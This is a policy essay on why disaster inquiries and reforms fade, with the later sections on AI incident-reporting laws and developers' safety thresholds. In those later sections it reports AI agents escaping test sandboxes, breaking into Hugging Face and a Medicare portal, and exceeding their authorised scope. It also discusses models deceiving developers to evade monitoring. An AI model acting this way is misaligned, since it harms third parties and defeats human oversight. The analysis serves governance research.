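A House of Lords committee reached similar conclusions in September 2024. It found that nobody was systematically monitoring recommendations and called for a new parliamentary committee to do so (UK Parliament, *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, 2024). An earlier Lords committee had proposed reforms to inquiries in 2014, and the new one called successive governments' failure to carry them out "inexcusable" (5 Essex Chambers, *What’s on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?*, 2024).

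In February 2025, the UK Government admitted in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) that there was too little accountability, and promised to examine reform. 2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers, counted six of the committee's nine recommendations as accepted. The committee's chair, Lord Norton, said the government had agreed with all the principal ones, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). Both can be right if the other three were minor or were for Parliament to decide.

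Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025) records that two months later a committee member was still asking when the government would act on what it had accepted. The Grenfell inquiry had asked for a public record of recommendations and their progress. By December 2025 the government had a web page, but it mostly linked to inquiry reports and had progress dashboards for only four inquiries.

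Inquiries have become slower and more expensive. In 2017 the average time to a final report was two and a half years (Rutter, 2017, *Cabinet Office urged to set up a permanent public inquiries unit*). Inquiries that finished in the five years before the Lords report took nearly five years. The average cost rose from £8.2 million in 2005–2014 to £69.4 million in the next ten years.

By the best available estimate, about one in five inquiry recommendations is adopted. Staff of another inquiry, into murders of babies at a hospital in Chester, reviewed 29 inquiries since 1994 and found that public bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations. The rate is low, but it counts a minor change in guidance the same as a new law. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told the Lords committee that implementation was ad hoc but that inquiries did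 lead to change.

The Lords committee also believed that acting on recommendations from the 2001 inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol might have prevented deaths in Mid Staffordshire, and that acting on those from the inquest into a fatal fire at Lakanal House might have prevented the Grenfell fire. These links are plausible, but nobody can list the disasters that departments prevented by following recommendations.

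The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* proposes a permanent Council of Inquiries and a power for Parliament to order an inquiry when the government refuses. These changes would help with an inquiry's mandate but not with carrying out its recommendations. After bushfires killed 173 people in 2009, the Australian state of Victoria appointed a former police chief, Neil Comrie, to monitor what officials did about its royal commission's recommendations.

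### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, after pressure from victims' families. In July 2004, less than four months before a presidential election, its five Republican and five Democratic members published a unanimous report with 41 recommendations. By the end of the year Congress had passed a law that created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, two of the commission's largest proposals.

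The commission's legal mandate ended that August, but its members raised private money and kept working. In December 2005 they graded the government on each recommendation and gave one A-minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds, five Fs and two incompletes. One F was for distributing security grants with too little regard for risk. A second law, in August 2007, partly fixed this and several other problems.

Congress made few changes to its own committees. The 9/11 Commission had found that the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and it recommended one main committee in each chamber. Over the next decade, the number of committees and subcommittees overseeing the department passed 100. The commission also recommended either a joint intelligence committee or one in each chamber that controlled both policy and funding, but Congress created neither.

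Congress created a director of national intelligence but did not merge its own committees. The first change took power from the head of the CIA, who had no vote in Congress, while the second would have taken it from the committee chairs whose support it needed. That probably explains the outcome better than the quality of the recommendations does, since the 9/11 Commission had described reform of congressional oversight as among its most important recommendations.

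### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers at the company that made the booster had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Gas had also damaged seals on earlier flights, but managers came to treat the damage as acceptable because those flights had returned safely.

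A presidential commission under William Rogers recommended redesigning the joint and setting up a safety office at NASA headquarters, and NASA did both. The new joint worked on all 110 later flights.

The organisational reform did not last as well. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people. The investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had again learned to accept a fault because earlier crews had survived it. The programme still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it.

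Between the two accidents, NASA flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Even if each flight had a 1 in 70 chance of disaster, close to the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be about 29%. The run was therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. But it made spending on safety look less urgent, and over the decade before *Columbia* was lost, the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power.

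### Israel's missing commission

Israel has not yet agreed on who should investigate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Under Israeli law, the government decides whether to set up a state commission of inquiry, but the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. A commission can summon witnesses and recommend action against individuals, though the government does not have to follow its recommendations.

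On 25 October 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised that everyone, including himself, would have to give answers, but only after the war, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*. The dispute later turned to who would appoint the inquiry, and Netanyahu said a panel chosen by the court would be biased. In December 2025 his ministers backed a bill under which the coalition and the opposition would each choose half the members and the government would set the mandate, according to Vanguard's *Netanyahu vows independence of commission of inquiry into Oct 7* (2025). In polls, more than 70% of Israelis wanted an independent commission.

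The bill, which would set up a six-member committee, passed its first reading in July 2026 while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*). The government then told the High Court that it had run out of time to pass the law before the election. In September the court postponed its ruling and gave the government until 15 January 2027 to say how it would investigate (Sharon, *High Court delays decision on October 7 state commission until after election*).

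Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority on 27 October 2026, though he stayed on as caretaker. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to set up a state commission of inquiry into the October 7 attack, the first of four votes the bill needs (Arab News, *Israeli opposition advances October 7 attack probe opposed by Netanyahu*). The commission's five members would examine the period from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and publish an interim report within a year (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*). A parliamentary committee moved the bill forward on 30 November (JNS, *‘Change bloc’ advances bills reversing judicial reforms*, 2026). The opposition leader, Gadi Eisenkot, had until 6 December to form a government, with a possible 14-day extension. If he succeeded, his cabinet could create the commission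 without a new law.

Netanyahu reasonably argues that an inquiry needs the trust of both political camps, but he rejected a compromise in which the chief justice and his conservative deputy would both have helped form the commission. He also has strong reasons to avoid a state commission. In 2024, the most recent one held him personally responsible for a stampede at Mount Meron that killed 45 people.

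*Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026) points out that the Israeli army has published detailed investigations of its own failures, but that these did not examine political leaders' decisions. The Agranat Commission gave its interim report within six months of the 1973 war. Even if parliament passes the new bill quickly, the equivalent report may not appear until more than four years after the October 7 attack.

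### How fast preparedness fades

American flood insurance gives an unusually clear measure of how long people respond to a disaster. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of flood insurance policies across the United States from 1990 to 2007, together with 643 floods that the president had declared disasters. He estimated

ln(policies per person) = Σ βτWcτ + αc + γst + εct

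for each community c, in state s and year t. Wcτ is 1 if a flood hit the community τ years earlier, and 0 otherwise. The term αc absorbs lasting features of the community, such as its geography, and γst absorbs anything that affected the whole state that year. What remains is error. Each βτ then gives the approximate percentage difference in insurance from the year before the flood, provided that chance decides which year a community floods.

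The number of insurance policies rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its starting level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the starting level. A town with 1,000 policies would have gained about 90 and then lost most or all of them.

Prices don't explain the pattern, because the federal government set them and did not raise them for communities that had flooded. New information doesn't explain it well either. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should hardly have changed an informed resident's estimate of flood risk. Insurance purchases also rose in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities.

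Gallagher suggests that residents forget the flood, or that people who remember it move away and newcomers don't know about it. Insurance take-up fell faster in communities with growing populations, which supports the second explanation, but the decline did not differ significantly between counties with high and low migration. His data cover whole communities, so he couldn't follow individual households.

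Marchio's history of American intelligence suggests that governments can forget as households do, even with files and permanent staff. In the 1970s Colby's staff tried reviewing failures and challenging the consensus, but both practices faded. Officials rediscovered them after the attacks of 2001, and the 2004 law required the agencies to carry out "red-team analysis" and to review the quality of their reports.

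Reforms decay partly because of staff turnover. If 15% of an agency's staff leave each year, only about 20% of those who lived through a disaster remain after ten years. Their successors inherit the reformed procedures but may not know the reasons for them, so they are more willing to skip them when busy.

Budget cuts also weaken reforms, because successful prevention and good luck look the same. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, 74% of decades will pass without one even if nobody does anything to prevent it. After ten years without a disaster, an official looking for savings sees a programme that seems to have done nothing.

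Reforms also tend to fit the last failure. After September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors to keep out hijackers. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still prevent more deaths than they cause.

A reform can also lose its sponsor. When Colby left office, the memoranda from his alert system stopped for two years. A new leader gets little credit for maintaining a predecessor's project.

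### Reforms that lasted

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes in the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Within three weeks the government appointed a commission, whose economic analysis compared the cost of higher dikes with the damage they would prevent. The commission recommended that defences for the most densely populated part of the coast withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year.

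Suppose a stronger dike lowers the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a flood would cause 50 billion euros of damage. The dike prevents an average of 45 million euros of damage a year, and this reasoning does not depend on anyone remembering the last flood.

A 1958 Dutch law authorised the great coastal works but did not include the standards themselves. By 1995 improvements to river dikes had fallen behind, partly because local people objected to losing houses and landscape. That year high rivers forced about 250,000 people to evacuate. The dikes held, but the Dutch needed this second scare before they made the standards law in 1996.

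The 1996 law set a standard for each protected area and required regular inspections of the dikes. Elected water boards raise their own taxes for much of this work. In 2011 inspectors found that about a third of the main defences did not meet the standards. The inspections exposed these failings before a flood occurred, and the government had a programme to pay for repairs.

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect the industry's plants. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In 1988, after regulators had shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators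 were sleeping on duty, the institute wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Federal regulation also became stricter, so the decline can't all be attributed to the inspections. They failed to prevent a serious problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

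In both countries, inspections recur whether or not anyone remembers the disaster, and inspectors can compare the results with a standard. Poor results have consequences, through a repair programme in one country and through insurance and professional embarrassment in the other. The power companies have a further reason to continue, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Gallagher's suggestion for households, multi-year or automatically renewing insurance, would similarly keep protection in place unless somebody decided to end it.

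People remember these two cases because the reforms lasted, so they can't show how often similar reforms fail. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised new defences within two months, and engineers expected to finish them in about 13 years. When Katrina struck 40 years later, the work was still incomplete. Congress had funded it year by year, and the law required no recurring test like the Dutch one. Some of the walls that failed, however, were finished but badly designed, and regular inspection would have helped only if the inspectors had questioned the design.

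## Official channels for AI warnings and their power to compel action

An inquiry can compel witnesses, but it begins only after a disaster. Governments have begun to set up channels through which warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) could arrive earlier. Most of these channels cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents built on them, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

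The EU has the strongest powers and the American states have the clearest deadlines.

| Channel | Who warns | Who receives the warning | Deadline | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident report | Developers of the most advanced models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Demand documents, test the model, restrict or recall it, impose fines |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | EU AI Office | None | The same, if it chooses |
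| California's SB 53 | Developers | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Review the report and pass it on; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers | State financial regulator | 72 hours | The state can seek penalties |
| British and American AI institutes | Government testers | Officials and the developer | None | Officials can use other laws; the developer can ignore the advice |
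| International and UN scientific reports | Scientists | All governments | None | Whatever national law allows |

### Reports and alerts in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

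A separate duty will cover AI used in sensitive areas such as medicine and hiring. Its stated purposes include early warning for the authorities, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). However, a July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains.

Outside experts can also warn the AI Office. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts for two-year terms. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's most strictly supervised category. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer.

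A majority of the members, at least 31, must approve an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. This prevents a few alarmed members from speaking for the rest. But if only ten members have the expertise to recognise a danger, they must persuade 21 others, who may want milder wording. The American Watch Committee's reports became bland in much the same way.

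After an alert from the panel, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed a board of national representatives. Article 90 sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to explain a decision to do nothing. The panel can therefore warn a body with authority but can't compel it to respond.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's web page *AI Scientific Panel*, updated on 5 November 2026, lists a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control of models, but no alert.

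While the Commission was choosing the panel, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) warned that national quotas could keep out the best people. Every member state was to have at least one expert, and 80% of the seats were reserved for Europeans. The concern was reasonable for a young field, but the final list includes several people whose job is testing frontier models.

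### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

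These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties had applied to developers for a year by then, but the office had no power to enforce them.

As far as outsiders can tell, by early November the Commission had used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading information, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

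OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed.

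Some press reports called this an investigation, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that month that a formal investigation was a possible later step. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

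### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review the report and may pass it to other parts of government, but it can't order the developer to change or withdraw the model.

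The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so embarrassment probably deters it more than the fine does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports and, from 2028, adds audits, which can find weaknesses before an incident occurs.

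Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. One of these requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and officials would hear about a disaster of that size without a reporting law.

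The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it need not cause injury or damage.

### Bodies that can test and advise

In May 2026, European authorities had a law but knew very little about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, although it has no power to make a company hand over a model or to delay a release.

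The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was also set up to test models under voluntary agreements. Companies have less reason to fear testers under such agreements, so they may grant access quickly, but they can also withhold it when the results might be most embarrassing.

The EU AI Act Newsletter describes a proposal by the writer Farrell to combine British technical expertise with the EU's legal power. The Commission has started in that direction. It is building secure environments to test models itself and is discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

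The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel work more slowly and for a wider audience. The Safety Report summarises research for governments without recommending particular policies. The 40-member UN panel warned in a preliminary report published in July 2026 that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). This strategic warning is addressed to all governments rather than to a particular official.

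The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel. A minister who hears the same warning from all three should therefore not count it as three independent opinions.

### Federal power without a fixed route to it

The US federal government has mostly relied on agreements and on laws written for other purposes. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

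The US government can act forcefully when it chooses to. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to an article in Lawfare, a US legal publication. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has called export controls a de facto kill switch for frontier models and said they raise serious due-process problems.

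Officials can compel action, but no set procedure connects an incident report or expert alert to the use of that power. They may act on a weak warning or ignore a strong one, and a developer can't tell in advance which findings would stop a release.

The US and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. They also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could matter a great deal if an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, because Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government. But Washington could explain the incident only if the company knew about it and had told somebody.

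### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began on 9 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself (KQED). It alerted the authorities before it knew whose models were responsible, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

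| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 5 |
| 2 August | The EU's enforcement powers take effect | 17 |
| 29 August | The Commission sends its first formal requests to developers | 44 |
| 9 October | The EU's scientific panel holds a special meeting | 85 |
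| 6 November | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents | 113 |

Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events over five days and suspected a leading AI company, but it could not tell which model was attacking it, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. OpenAI had records that could explain the attack, but for several days nobody connected them to it. OpenAI has said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure (HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers*).

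The clearest legal duty fell on the organisation that was breached. HSF Kramer explains that under British and EU data protection law, a breach of personal data is reportable whether or not a human carried it out. The organisation must notify the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

It is less clear that OpenAI had to report anything in the United States. New York's law was not yet in force. In California, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require serious harm and did not apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the fourth did. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have used every means they had to finish the task. The test was probably not designed to produce an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage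 was limited.

If OpenAI's lawyers had given each of those three conditions an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance that all three were met would be only about 22%. Investigators would need details of the incident to determine whether all three were met, but the law requires disclosure of those details only if they were.

In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that this evaluation was internal. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Commission has also said that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case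 by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected that this "is not enough for legal certainty" (MLex (2026)).

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the Commission's scientific panel, but the argument is his and his co-author's, not the panel's. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but it remains unclear whether the next developer would have to report one, and its lawyers may advise against doing so.

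### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

None of the AI laws described above required OpenAI to tell Australia. If an incident is serious enough, the EU requires a report to its AI Office, and California requires one to a state office. Australian privacy law requires the body that holds personal information to notify people if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. If the agents reached any personal records, that duty would probably have fallen on the agency running the portal, which may not have known what had happened.

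A reporting deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of learning about the access, the report would have arrived between one and five weeks earlier. But OpenAI had already taken at least six weeks to notice. Virkkunen said that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Noticing sooner requires better monitoring inside the company.

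### Proposals for earlier disclosure

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what governments believe about the risks. These events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They would keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

They also want regular reports on models that companies use internally but have not released. These are often the most capable models, and companies may run them with fewer safeguards during tests. The research organisation METR has argued for periodic reports because tying reports to releases encourages companies to rush their assessments. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also recommends rules for internal use and calls the attack a clear warning shot.

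In an emergency, a long form could distract the people trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report once the incident is over. The full report would cover how hard the test environment was to escape, how the company detected the breach, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier signs. Officials would need investigative powers to get answers that the company left out.

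They would also have states share reports with federal agencies, because a state emergency office can do little about a threat to national security. Some state laws restrict such sharing. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so a report to the Commission could also reach the US or UK government.

These proposals would improve the information officials receive, but most don't specify what officials must do with it. An American dam owner's emergency plan lists who calls whom at each level of danger, including at night. An equivalent for AI would name the official who can ask a developer, at any hour, to shut down a model, and the people that official should warn next. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a dedicated oversight body (Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*), which would at least make someone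 responsible for such a plan.

### Employees who warn

A company can only report what its managers know and are willing to disclose. After the attack on Hugging Face, an anonymous OpenAI insider claimed that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Attack Surface AI. Media reports also suggested that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, which is one reason to give employees a channel to a regulator that can check them.

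The EU has introduced a confidential whistleblower tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. This requirement resembles a duty to respond, though the response comes from the company the employee is worried about.

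California's protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and engineers on other teams who discover a problem may therefore have less protection than safety staff. Covering everyone would bring in more mistaken reports and some personal grievances, but a regulator can discard a weak report in an afternoon. If an employee loses a job for making a good report, colleagues may be reluctant to come forward for years.

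### Objections to wider reporting

More reporting could make the important cases harder to find. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems already counts an indirect link between the AI and the harm, such as when a doctor acts on the AI's wrong analysis (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). A hospital unsure whether software contributed to a bad outcome may ask the supplier to report it to be safe.

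After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems. If an automatic filter caught all three and also flagged 0.1% of the harmless runs, reviewers would have 144 cases to check, of which about 2% would be real. At two hours per case, this would take one person about seven weeks. If the filter flagged 5% of the harmless runs, it would take about seven years.

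The first filter is affordable, but nobody has shown that a regulator could rely on one that good. The researcher Küsters, quoted by cep, similarly says that it is much easier to find signs of trouble in a model's reasoning in one known case than to raise an alert in time among huge numbers of ordinary runs.

Companies also object that reports could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Confidential reports reduce both dangers, and regulators could publish anonymous totals. But too much secrecy can prevent useful outside analysis. Much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from outsiders working from public information, including employees of OpenAI's competitors. A sensible compromise is to publish what happened and how long it took to detect, but withhold details that would help someone repeat the attack.

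The shortage of technical staff is harder to fix. An emergency office that receives a two-page report about a model's behaviour may have nobody who can judge whether its explanation is plausible. The office can borrow experts from an AI institute or hire auditors, but some of them will have worked for the companies or hope to. The EU's panel gives advice, but its members have other jobs. Until the Commission can test models in its own facilities, it will depend heavily on developers' accounts of what their models did.

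## Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves in advance

Until regulators can test models themselves, much depends on developers' own rules. These are usually if-then commitments, which are promises about what the company will do if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The company names a capability threshold, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, and chooses tests that should show when a model reaches it. It also states which safeguards the model must then have, and promises to stop training or withhold the release if they are missing.

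Suppose a company requires constant monitoring of any model that can write a working attack on a power grid. If tests in March show that a new model can do this, and the monitoring won't be ready until May, the company waits until May. Nobody has to agree beforehand on when such a model will arrive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the parts that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development and plans for oversight and for updating the policy.

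### What the three policies require

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

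OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

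In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged unconditionally to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safeguards and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company's tests have alert thresholds below those levels, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before the model's general release.

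### What set off the pauses of 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a coming model, Astra, reaches the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before from internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This is close to how an if-then commitment should work, because the company acted within a day, without waiting for confirmation.

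OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The rule was easier to satisfy than it sounds, because OpenAI had to halt only until it had specified Critical safeguards, and it wrote the specification itself while preparing the release. The safeguards may be good, but the rule doesn't set a standard for how well they must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published by the newsletter ailabwatch in 2025, makes this objection and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

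The Critical threshold also did not help with the attack on Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra and happened when no OpenAI model had a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring did not then cover every training and test run in which models used tools.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August it disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training with rewards for completing tasks) for its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons.

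The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was worthwhile because the weaknesses were real, even though the incident did little harm.

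In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision sounds more like a judgement about one model than the result of a published threshold.

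Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

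| When in 2026 | What the developer did | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses risky research runs | Incident |
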